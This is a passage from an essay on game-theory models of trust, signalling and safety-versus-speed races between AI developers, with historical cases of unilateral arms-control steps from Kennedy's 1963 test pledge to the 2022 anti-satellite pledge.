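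### How much trust is enough

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) models how countries that distrust each other can use costly signals to build trust. The model also suits companies. A *trustworthy* rival prefers to hold back if the other side does, as in the assurance game, while an *untrustworthy* one prefers to race whatever the other side does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Trust is the probability one side assigns to the other being trustworthy.

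Suppose company A is itself trustworthy and gets the following payoffs.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **A races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *t* be the probability A assigns to B being trustworthy, and suppose B holds back if it is trustworthy and races if it is not. A's expected payoff is 4*t* from holding back and 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*), or *t* + 2, from racing. Holding back is at least as good when 4*t* ≥ *t* + 2, so A needs to be at least two-thirds confident that B is trustworthy. The threshold was one half in the earlier assurance game because the payoff from mutual racing was 1 there instead of 2.

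Suppose A starts out 50% confident that B is trustworthy, and B does something that 90% of trustworthy companies would do and 30% of untrustworthy ones. Out of 100 companies like B, 45 of the 50 trustworthy ones would send this signal, along with 15 of the 50 untrustworthy ones. A can therefore be 45/60, or 75%, confident that B is trustworthy, which is above the threshold, so A holds back. If instead 80% of untrustworthy companies would send the signal, it would come from 45 trustworthy companies and 40 untrustworthy ones. A's confidence would then rise only to 53%, and A would race.

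Silence is also informative once people expect a signal. In the first case, only 5 of the 40 companies that stay silent are trustworthy, so A's trust in a silent company would fall to 12.5%. A company with good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting its model weights, might lose its rivals' trust because others have started to disclose.

The same signal may not be enough for a more suspicious rival. If A starts out only 30% confident, the first signal raises its confidence to 56%, and A still races. A second, equally informative signal would raise it to 79%. But a company that faked the first signal would probably fake a similar one, so the second usually has to be harder to imitate to be as informative.

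### How large the first step should be

Some scholars of international relations doubt that signals like the one in the example exist. *Offensive realists*, who hold that countries must assume the worst about each other, describe a "Goldilocks problem". If a conciliatory step is safe, hostile countries will take it too, so taking it won't show which countries are peaceful. If it is risky enough to deter hostile countries, peaceful ones will also be afraid to take it.

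*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes a two-round version of Kydd's model in which the solution is to choose the right stakes for the first round. Suppose an untrustworthy company has the payoffs above with the 3 and the 4 swapped. Two companies each think there is a one-in-three chance that the other is trustworthy, which is too low for either to hold back if they meet only once. In the two-round version, the first-round payoffs are a fraction of those in the second. Everyone expects trustworthy companies to hold back in the first round and untrustworthy ones to race. If both hold back, they trust each other in the second round; otherwise, both race. An untrustworthy company can therefore hold back at first and then take advantage of its rival's trust.

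The table gives the total each type can expect over both rounds.

| First-round stakes, compared with the second | Trustworthy: hold back first | Trustworthy: race first | Untrustworthy: hold back first | Untrustworthy: race first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One quarter** | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| **One half** | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| **Equal** | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

If the first-round stakes are a quarter of the second-round stakes, an untrustworthy company gains by holding back to win undeserved trust, so holding back is no longer a reliable signal. If the stakes are equal, even trustworthy companies race. Setting the first-round stakes at half works, because trustworthy companies then do better by holding back and untrustworthy ones do better by racing. With these payoffs, anything between 40% and 67% of the second-round stakes would work. If trust were only 20%, the first-round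 stakes would have to be smaller and within a narrower range, between 22% and 29%.

Kydd concluded that trustworthy players can always find such a step, however much they distrust each other at first. But in this model it is also stable for both sides to race in both rounds, whatever the stakes, because neither side gains by holding back alone. Kydd set that outcome aside as unrealistic for players who trust each other enough to do better.

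Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played for money. They randomly paired the players, gave each a trustworthy or untrustworthy set of payoffs, and told them how likely it was that their partner was trustworthy. The first-round stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice the second-round stakes. As the model predicts, two trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Trustworthy players sent less than 60% of the cooperative signals when the first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest.

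However, people cooperated much less than the model predicts. Averaged over all levels of initial trust, pairs of trustworthy players cooperated in the second round just over 40% of the time at the best stakes. Even when players knew that their partner had a two-in-three chance of being trustworthy, the figure peaked at 54%. When the chance was one in three, 60–80% of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. Many players were so pessimistic that they gave up expected earnings. With high initial trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, trustworthy players could expect to make $0.91 by cooperating first and $0.65 by refusing. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that policymakers may be more rational than students, but the result suggests that a well-chosen first step will often fail between companies that would both prefer to hold back.

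Reassurance works in Kydd's model if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation, which may not be true in AI. A developer that takes catastrophic risks seriously might be less willing, because it thinks that letting a careless rival get ahead would be a disaster. Suppose a trustworthy company that holds back while its rival races ends up with −4 points instead of 0. When trust is one in three, it will accept first-round stakes of at most 18% of the second-round stakes. An untrustworthy company will imitate any first step with stakes below 40%, so no step the trustworthy company would accept can set it apart. Its concern about catastrophe may then lead it to race.

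### When trust is not enough

Suppose company A's payoff from racing against a restrained rival is 5 instead of 3. A's payoffs are then those of a prisoner's dilemma, so nothing B discloses can make A hold back in a single round.

A rival may also not want any agreement. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) argues from declassified documents that the United States did not want one in 1955, when it and the Soviet Union were close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty.

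The best reply is that payoffs can change. Askell and colleagues list five factors that make AI developers more likely to cooperate. One is high trust, and the other four are about payoffs. In the original example, A needed to be two-thirds confident. A one-point change in any of the four payoff factors lowers that threshold to one half.

| Factor | Meaning | One-point change | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
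| **Shared upside** | Mutual restraint is worth more | 4 becomes 5 | 50% |
| **Low exposure** | Holding back alone costs less | 0 becomes 1 | 50% |
| **Low advantage** | Racing against a restrained rival gains less | 3 becomes 2 | 50% |
| **Shared downside** | Mutual racing is worse | 2 becomes 1 | 50% |

A disclosure that raised A's trust from 40% to 55% would change what A does if any one of these payoff changes had been made, but not otherwise. Disclosure and a change in payoffs can therefore work together even when neither would be enough alone.

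Askell and colleagues expect customers who pay more for safe products to increase the gains from mutual cooperation and reduce the loss to a company that cooperates alone. They expect fines and legal liability to reduce what a company gains by racing while others cooperate, and to leave companies worse off if they all race. Companies could also agree to share the gains from advanced AI, so that losing the race would matter less. OpenAI made a related promise in 2018 to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are closely matched, because each has more to gain from a small cut in safety work. It is also harder when companies disagree about the risks, since a cautious company expects a less worried one to take advantage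 and fears the result more.

Openness mainly affects trust, but Askell and colleagues think it can also reduce exposure and the temptation to race. They suggest that companies explain their decisions about what to release, let outsiders visit, and pay people to find flaws, but they don't recommend publishing everything. They argue that openness works best when companies increase it step by step in response to each other, because each step then puts less at risk and gives a company less to gain by breaking off. But the steps don't build trust if they are so small that an untrustworthy company loses nothing by matching them.

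### Repetition and terms that can be checked

Companies that meet repeatedly may hold back even when racing alone would gain them the most in a single round. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a computer tournament to see which strategies did well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat*, each strategy played 200 moves against every other entry, itself and a program that chose at random. Players scored 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a player who defected against a cooperator scored 5 and the cooperator scored 0. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won. It cooperates first, then copies its opponent's last move. Simpson (2018), in *Game Theory and Peace Research*, notes that it won two such tournaments.

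Tit for tat never outscores its opponent. Against a program that always defects, it loses 204 points to 199. It did well overall because two copies of it score 600 points each, while two programs that always defect score only 200 each.

To see why repetition matters, suppose A gets 5 points for racing alone, 4 for mutual restraint and 2 for mutual racing, and B plays tit for tat. After each round there is a 50% chance of another. A can expect 8 points in total if it always holds back. If it always races, it gets 5 in the first round and 2 in any later ones, for an expected total of 7. Holding back is better, although A would race if the game had only one round. If the chance of another round is only 20%, A can expect 5 points from holding back and 5.5 from racing. The expected totals are equal when the chance is one in three.

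Very fast AI progress would be a serious problem for cooperation. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development could resemble a game with one round, because companies would have little time to respond to each other. A developer that expects the next model to decide who wins has no reason to worry about retaliation.

Tit for tat also depends on each side seeing what the other has done. Suppose again that the chance of another round is 50%, but B takes one extra round to notice that A is racing. A then gets 5 points in each of the first two rounds it races, so its expected total rises from 7 to 8.5, more than the 8 it gets from holding back. A rival can see immediately whether a company has published a system card, but it may take months to learn that the company has cut its safety testing or started a larger training run. Developers can therefore reciprocate disclosures more easily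 than restraint.

A mistake can also leave the two companies taking turns racing. If B wrongly thinks A has raced, B races in the next round. A copies that move a round later, when B has returned to holding back, and the pattern repeats. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 4. Askell and colleagues suggest some forgiveness, so that one misunderstanding doesn't start a long cycle of distrust. But forgiveness also lets a cheat get away with more, so it works better when a company can check what happened.

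Agreed terms make it easier to respond in kind because they state in advance what counts as breaking them. Without them, Askell and colleagues note, there may be no clear line between cooperating and defecting, and so no clear point at which to retaliate. They add that some actors have cited the difficulty of monitoring autonomous weapons as a reason not to accept strict rules on these weapons.

The same paper compares two American industries' attempts to regulate themselves. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, is generally considered less successful than the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among their operators. Askell and colleagues suggest that the nuclear program may have done better because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor it and impose meaningful penalties. AI developers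 could set up their own inspections but would need a government for that kind of enforcement.

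## Unilateral steps in arms control and how rivals responded

Six unilateral arms control moves by governments since 1963 give some idea of how rivals respond outside the laboratory. In five of them, a country gave something up or promised to. In the sixth, in 2010, the United States only published its warhead count. The cases are therefore better evidence about announced restraint than about disclosure.

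### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests, 1963

On 10 June 1963, less than eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, President John F. Kennedy declared that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech records that Kennedy also announced talks in Moscow on a test ban treaty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech* quotes him as saying that the declaration was "no substitute for a formal binding treaty" but might help to achieve one.

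The United States gave up little by making the pledge, because it could still test underground and could return to atmospheric tests if anyone else did. Officials had good reason to keep that option open. The Soviet Union had ended an earlier pause in testing in September 1961 by suddenly beginning a long series of explosions, and the United States needed until April 1962 to resume its own atmospheric tests. A list of documents published by the State Department shows that officials discussed preparations for overseas atmospheric tests on 18 June 1963, eight days after the speech. Kennedy did suffer minor political damage at home, where the Columbus Dispatch called the offer an "appeasement cue".

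The Soviet Union could easily check whether the Americans were keeping their word, because an explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can detect. Underground tests are harder to detect from a distance and easier to confuse with earthquakes.

The Soviet government responded quickly. *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023) describes how Soviet authorities turned off their radio jammers so that citizens could hear the speech, printed it in full in the main newspapers, and paused testing without formally announcing it. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production five days after the speech. Within ten days, the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline.

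Negotiators initialed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July, 45 days after the speech. It banned all nuclear tests except underground ones, so both countries could keep developing new weapons. Over the following months, each side announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons, and pulled some troops back from the front lines in Central Europe. Bunn notes that the two sides consulted informally about these cuts but did not negotiate them in detail or verify them. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

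In passages from *The Kennedy Experiment* that Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni explains why the exchange stalled by autumn. Western hopes were higher than the administration liked, West Germany objected bitterly, and an election year was approaching. The Soviet Union had also begun making its own offers, which Washington had to match or spoil the new mood. His explanation implies that a first mover can lose control of the exchange even when its rival cooperates. Bunn, writing in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions*, objects that Etzioni missed further initiatives under President Lyndon Johnson.

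People still disagree about how much of this Kennedy planned. Bunn maintains that Kennedy knew of Osgood's book and drew on its strategy, GRIT. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he heard of GRIT only much later and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. The New York Review of Books attributed the treaty mainly to the shock of the Cuban crisis and Khrushchev's desperate need to escape the cost of the arms race. The two governments were already moving towards a treaty when Kennedy made the pledge, since he could announce the Moscow talks in the same speech. The pledge may have sped them up, but it wasn't the reason they wanted a treaty.

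### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons program. The country destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses. This was a modest sacrifice for a country with thousands of nuclear weapons, and the government said that biological weapons were not militarily useful. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* argues that this explanation was misleading, because secret American field trials had shown that the weapons could kill huge numbers of people, and that Nixon was trying to persuade other countries that they weren't worth acquiring.

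The Soviet Union could not see inside American laboratories, and in the late 1960s the United States gave it reason to be suspicious by running a covert deception operation that falsely implied the Americans had a secret biological weapons program. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" that may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never ended their program, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' review of their book.

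Nixon's announcement came while Soviet officials were arguing about their own program, a debate that Zilinskas (2016) reconstructs in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*. The program had achieved little in the late 1960s, and some senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Nixon's decision may have helped their case. But Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the program, probably told them the Americans had merely moved their work to private companies and university laboratories. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the country's leaders, wanted money for genetic engineering and knew the leaders would sooner pay for weapons than for medicines.

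Smirnov and Ovchinnikov won. At the end of 1971, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the program. The Soviet records are still secret, so Zilinskas relies largely on interviews with scientists who did not have access to the highest-level decisions, and has to infer much of what Smirnov argued. Zilinskas names five other reasons for the expansion besides the scientists' lobbying:

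- the old program gave its supporters an institutional base;
- a large civilian biotechnology industry could provide cover;
- the armed forces wanted any new technology that the West had;
- military planners thought the balance of power favored the United States, and saw uses for the weapons in a war with it or with China;
- the government had a good chance of keeping the work secret.

None of these depended much on whether Nixon was telling the truth.

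The United States, the Soviet Union and other countries nevertheless signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for on-site verification. The Soviet Union violated it from the start and ran what became the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons program in history. President Boris Yeltsin admitted this in 1992, though Russian officials have since gone back to denying it.

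American openness seems to have helped Soviet weapons designers. In the 1970s the United States declassified many documents from its old program, and the two historians found that one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design in those papers. The United States moved to reclassify many of the documents in 2001, but copies had been circulating for decades.

### The Soviet test moratorium, 1985–1987

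Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985, and the Soviet Union stopped all nuclear testing on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. A year later, the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* reported that Gorbachev had extended the halt until the start of 1987 and challenged President Ronald Reagan to sign a test ban treaty.

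The moratorium was a much greater burden on the Soviet Union than Kennedy's pledge had been on the United States, because it covered underground tests. It was an installment cost, one the Soviet Union kept incurring for as long as it refrained from testing and the United States did not. The United States carried out 23 tests in the meantime, according to a secret memorandum of 8 December 1986, in which senior Soviet officials warned that further abstention might harm Soviet security (Wilson Center, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, 1986). Gorbachev also had to reassure Soviet citizens, who had written to the leadership in what he called a "tone of alarm".

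American officials said that they would have difficulty verifying a moratorium. On 5 December 1985 Gorbachev offered to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union to resolve suspicions of cheating if the United States joined the moratorium. Time described this as a break with 25 years of Soviet refusals to let foreigners into sensitive military sites, and reported that the administration began to take notice. Inspections could have addressed the concern about verification, but American officials also wanted to continue some tests to develop Reagan's space-based missile defenses.

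The United States never joined the moratorium. In March 1986 Gorbachev promised that the Soviet Union would not test until the United States tested. The White House replied that further American tests would be necessary in the near future, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban--as Long as U.S. Refrains*.

The administration had dismissed the proposal as a propaganda ploy, and the Soviet memorandum partly supports that view. It treated the moratorium's political effect as valuable even though the Americans had refused to join. It recommended resuming tests only after the first American test of 1987 and keeping their number at about the earlier level to preserve the diplomatic benefit. It also proposed broadcasting the announcement late in the week, when Western media covered world events most fully. An American government analysis in the files of the Reagan Library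 (1986) had similarly concluded that August that Gorbachev was mainly addressing Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States.

Even so, the officials recommended returning to the moratorium at any time if the United States stopped testing. They seem to have wanted both a test ban and credit for proposing one, and outsiders who saw only the publicity could not have told how much they wanted each.

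Both countries tested again in February 1987. They later negotiated better verification for two older treaties that limited the size of underground explosions. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force. Neither result can confidently be attributed to the moratorium.

### The nuclear initiatives of autumn 1991

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced large unilateral cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield. According to Bunn, the United States brought all but a small force in Europe home from around the world and destroyed most of the weapons it brought back. It also removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships and took its strategic bombers off alert.

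These cuts would have been a serious sacrifice a few years earlier. The United States had kept many of the weapons to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, but by 1991 an invasion was very unlikely. It was more worried that a collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its own warheads, and hoped that Gorbachev would withdraw them too.

Neither side had an agreed way to check what the other did. Gorbachev nevertheless responded on 5 October with similarly sweeping reductions, and Russia continued them after the Soviet Union dissolved in December. Bunn calls these the fastest nuclear arms reductions ever.

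No treaty on tactical weapons followed. The cuts probably happened faster because nobody had to negotiate terms or win ratification, but without a treaty the United States also had little recourse when its officials later suspected that Russia had not entirely kept its promises.

### The American warhead count, 2010

On 3 May 2010 the Defense Department announced that the United States had 5,113 nuclear warheads in its stockpile as of 30 September 2009. The government had kept the current total secret for decades, but publishing it gave enemies little they could use. Other countries could not count the warheads themselves.

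Britain followed three weeks later, when its new government said its stockpile would not exceed 225 warheads. France had already said in 2008 that it would have fewer than 300. Russia and China, the countries whose secrecy most concerned the United States, did not publish totals. The announcement did not lead to a treaty either. The United States and Russia had already signed New START, which limited their deployed long-range weapons, in April 2010.

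Even allies did not publish their warhead numbers consistently. The United States stopped in 2019 and resumed in 2021. That year, Britain raised its ceiling to 260 warheads and began disclosing less about how many it had ready for use.

### The pledge on anti-satellite tests, 2022

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct such destructive tests. The promise required little sacrifice, because the United States had not destroyed a satellite since 2008 and kept the ability to do so. Other countries can easily detect a violation, because debris from a destroyed satellite stays in orbit for years.

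Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Australia, Switzerland and France had made the same promise by the end of the year. On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted by 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on all countries to make the promise. Russia and China voted against, and India, which had tested a weapon of this kind in 2019, abstained. Bunn wrote in June 2023 that scores of countries had signed on to the American initiative. Scores had voted for the resolution, but only about a dozen had made the pledge themselves. The resolution is not binding, and no treaty has followed.

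None of the countries that quickly joined had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile. The pledge helped build a norm, which may make future tests more embarrassing, but it did not restrain any of the three other countries that had carried out such tests.

### What might explain the different responses

| Unilateral step | Cost to the sender | Could rivals check? | What the main rivals did | Treaty afterwards |
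|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atmospheric tests, 1963** | Low | Yes | Matched it | Yes |
| **Biological weapons, 1969** | Low | No | Secretly expanded their own program | Yes, but the Soviet Union broke it |
| **All nuclear tests, 1985** | High | Partly | Continued testing | No |
| **Tactical weapons, 1991** | Fairly low | No | Made similar cuts | No |
| **Warhead count, 2010** | Low | No | Published no totals | No |
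| **Anti-satellite tests, 2022** | Low | Yes | Declined to join | No |

According to the theory of costly signals, steps that require more sacrifice should achieve more. Here the step that required the most sacrifice achieved the least, while the two that rivals matched required little or fairly little. Perhaps governments find it easiest to give up weapons that have lost their value, and the other side often wants to be rid of the same weapons. But a rival may have to give up a lot to match a step even when the sender gave up little. Soviet leaders came to see great promise in biological weapons just as the Americans were discarding them. Similarly, Russia and China have more to gain from threatening satellites than the United States does, because American forces depend on satellites heavily.

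A rival's ability to verify a unilateral step was neither necessary nor sufficient for a favorable response. Gorbachev matched Bush's cuts without inspections, and Russia refused to join an anti-satellite pledge that anyone with good radar could monitor. Verification mattered more for whether states later kept their commitments. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program for about two decades, but it could never have hidden atmospheric nuclear tests.

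Bunn cites the anti-satellite pledge and American commitments on the military use of AI as examples of small unilateral steps. Both are political promises without the force of a treaty, but the AI commitments are harder to verify, because a destroyed satellite leaves debris, whereas autonomous weapons are hard to monitor.

A change of leadership explains some of the responses. The Soviet Union was falling apart in the autumn of 1991, and Gorbachev had sought deep cuts in nuclear weapons for years before Bush acted. Britain published its warhead ceiling two weeks after a new government took office. In 1985 the new leader, Gorbachev, was the one making the offer, and his arrival did not change what Reagan wanted. But Khrushchev had been in power for years when he responded to Kennedy, so a new leader isn't essential. It may be enough that something, such as a frightening crisis, makes the existing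 leader want a way out of the confrontation.

The cases fit the two games fairly well. In 1963 and 1991 both governments wanted the result and needed one of them to go first, as in the assurance game. In 1985 the Reagan administration preferred to continue testing whether or not the Soviet Union did, so a Soviet halt gave it no reason to stop. The reciprocity view best fits the cases in which the rival's interests already favored restraint. The Soviet memorandum of 1986 is good evidence that concern for reputation can help sustain a unilateral step, even one that required as much sacrifice as the moratorium.

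Six cases are too few to separate these explanations, and they are not a representative sample. People remember unilateral steps that succeeded, and advocates cite them. Bunn, arguing for new initiatives by President Joe Biden, described the steps of 1963 and 1991 as successes, and the Soviet moratorium would have been a less encouraging example. Many smaller gestures that rivals ignored have probably left little trace outside the archives.

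Governments also choose when to take unilateral steps. Kennedy's advisers sounded out the Soviet government informally before the speech, and an administration that expects a refusal may never make an offer. The known cases may therefore exaggerate how often such steps succeed and how much the steps themselves contributed to the successes. A fairer test would count every unilateral step over some period, including those that drew no response, and compare what rivals did afterward with what they were already doing.

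## How knowing more about rivals can speed up a race

In the models of trust described earlier, a disclosure helps by showing that a developer is careful. But test results and training figures mostly show how capable a developer is, which may reassure or alarm a rival. In some models of technology races, teams behave more safely when they know less about each other.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

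Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race to build the first very powerful AI. It has four rules:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner builds the AI, which works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

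Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins.

With two teams, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster depends on what the teams know.

*Neither team knows its own capability or its rival's.* Both choose full safety, so the risk of disaster is zero. A team that cut its safety to 90% would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, but its AI would work only 90% of the time. Its overall chance of success would fall to 49%, so it has no reason to cut.

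When each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability. If the rival does this, the rival's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so a team with capability *c* and safety *s* wins with probability *c* − *s*. The team's overall chance of success is *s*(*c* − *s*), which is highest when *s* is half of *c*. Because both teams follow this rule, the stronger team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one in three.

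When both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead. Suppose A's capability is 1.5 and B's is 1.2. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 1.0, and B could beat it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. B would prefer an almost 20% chance of success to letting A win, so A has to lower its safety to 0.3. A then scores 1.2, which B could match only by giving up safety altogether, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If each team had known only its own capability, A would have chosen 0.75 and won with a 25% risk of disaster.

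Knowing each other's capabilities makes the race safer when the teams are far apart. If B's capability were 0.3, A could take full precautions and still win. But close races are common enough that the average risk over all pairs of teams is 42%, compared with 33% when capabilities are private. With private capabilities, a team takes large risks only if it is weak, and such a team wins only if its rival is even weaker. Both teams are in the bottom quarter of the range in one race out of 16, whereas they are within a quarter of the range of each other in seven out of 16.

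The formulas in the paper give the following risks of disaster for two teams.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **2** | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **1** | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **1** | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowing more about each other's capabilities doesn't always put teams in more danger, although the paper's abstract says it does. When the maximum capability is 1 and enmity is 0.5, teams are safer if they know each other's capabilities. The laggard gains less by overtaking, so the leader can maintain a safety level equal to twice its lead. When the maximum capability is much higher, cutting safety gains a team little, and the risk is small whether capabilities are private or public, but it is proportionally higher when they are public. With a maximum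 of 10 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 1.3% if capabilities are private and 9.7% if they are public.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to knowing nothing about their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI. Developers now know much more. Kaplan writes that they can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company deciding whether to publish its results is therefore choosing between the last two columns of the table.

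### How much a small lead is worth

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the assumptions but added luck. Two states compete, and the one whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵐᵈ), where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. The state with the lower score often wins by luck when decisiveness is low, but when it is very high, the result is the same as in the older model.

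Suppose the two states are equally capable, both know it, and enmity is 1. Each then does best to choose a safety level of 2/*m*, or full safety if *m* is 2 or less.

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety each state chooses | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| **4** | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| **20** | 88% | 10% | 90% |
| **No luck at all** | 100% | 0% | 100% |

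Luck therefore matters most in close races, which are the most dangerous when capabilities are public. It matters less when capabilities are private, because each state expects the gap to be fairly large and luck is less likely to overturn a large lead. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above 6, and safer below 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time.

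In another version of the race, the loser can also cause a disaster, for instance by testing the technology before the winner finishes. Each state then takes less care, because it controls only part of the total risk. This version fits AI better than the original, since several companies run powerful models at the same time.

The paper illustrates the model with historical races. The United States did not treat its satellite program as urgent until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. It then hurried and launched its own satellite about four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. But secrecy can also make a race worse. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Franklin Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

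Long-range missiles fit the model less well. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the American buildup to the belief that the country was behind. In the model, a state that knows it is so far ahead should slow down, but the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

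Nobody can measure how decisive the AI race is, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states will think a race more decisive if they expect fast progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. They became secretive as a bomb began to seem achievable. Similarly, an AI company that expects to compete over many generations of models can accept coming second with one of them. But a company that expects AI to start improving itself soon may think that a lead of a few weeks will decide the race, and learning that a rival is close behind would then give it a strong reason to cut corners.

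In such a race, companies may not be able to rely on tit for tat either. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race of many rounds with a large prize at the end. In the model, adding tit for tat to the available strategies did not make the outcome any safer. If the prize is large enough, a team can ignore safety throughout and still come out ahead, even though its rival stops cooperating after the first round.

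### Openness about methods, safety, capabilities and goals

Companies can choose what to be open about. Bostrom (2017) assessed several kinds of openness separately in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* and reached a different conclusion about each.

*Science and source code.* If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so the race becomes closer. Bostrom worries that the leader then can't pause without being overtaken. Suppose a developer needs six months to make a finished system controllable. With a lead of a year it can take that time, but with a lead of one month it would have to let a possibly less careful rival go first. The same applies if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In *Racing to the Precipice*, narrowing the range of capabilities has a similar effect. Halving it from 2 to 1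 raises the risk from 42% to 67% when enmity is 1 and capabilities are public.

Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques unambiguously good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Developers get more objective feedback about a system's capabilities than about its safety, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Outsiders can therefore contribute more by checking a system's safety than by checking its capabilities.

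Sharing information about AI capabilities has mixed effects. Governments and the public can prepare better if they know what AI can do and what developers expect next. It could also help a government see when to take control of a project. But the same information may make the race worse.

Bostrom generally welcomes openness about goals and governance. Rivals who believe they would share in the benefits of a competitor's success have less reason to put speed before safety. This amounts to lower enmity. In the first row of the earlier table, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 42% to 23% when capabilities are public.

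Bostrom also noticed that if a company can stop publishing whenever it likes, its early openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Early openness does less harm than later openness, though, because most of what a company publishes early would have spread anyway by the time AI becomes dangerous.

### Inspections that reveal too much

It is hard for rivals to check that each other is holding back without also learning about each other's capabilities. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason countries so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Inspections thorough enough to prove that a country is complying also show inspectors where its bases are vulnerable, what other weapons it has and how weak it is. Fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, Coe and Vaynman point out, because a country could prove its compliance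 by allowing such inspections.

Inspections under an agreement must therefore be good enough to deter the inspected country from cheating, without revealing so much that the inspecting country would rather break the agreement and exploit what it has learned.

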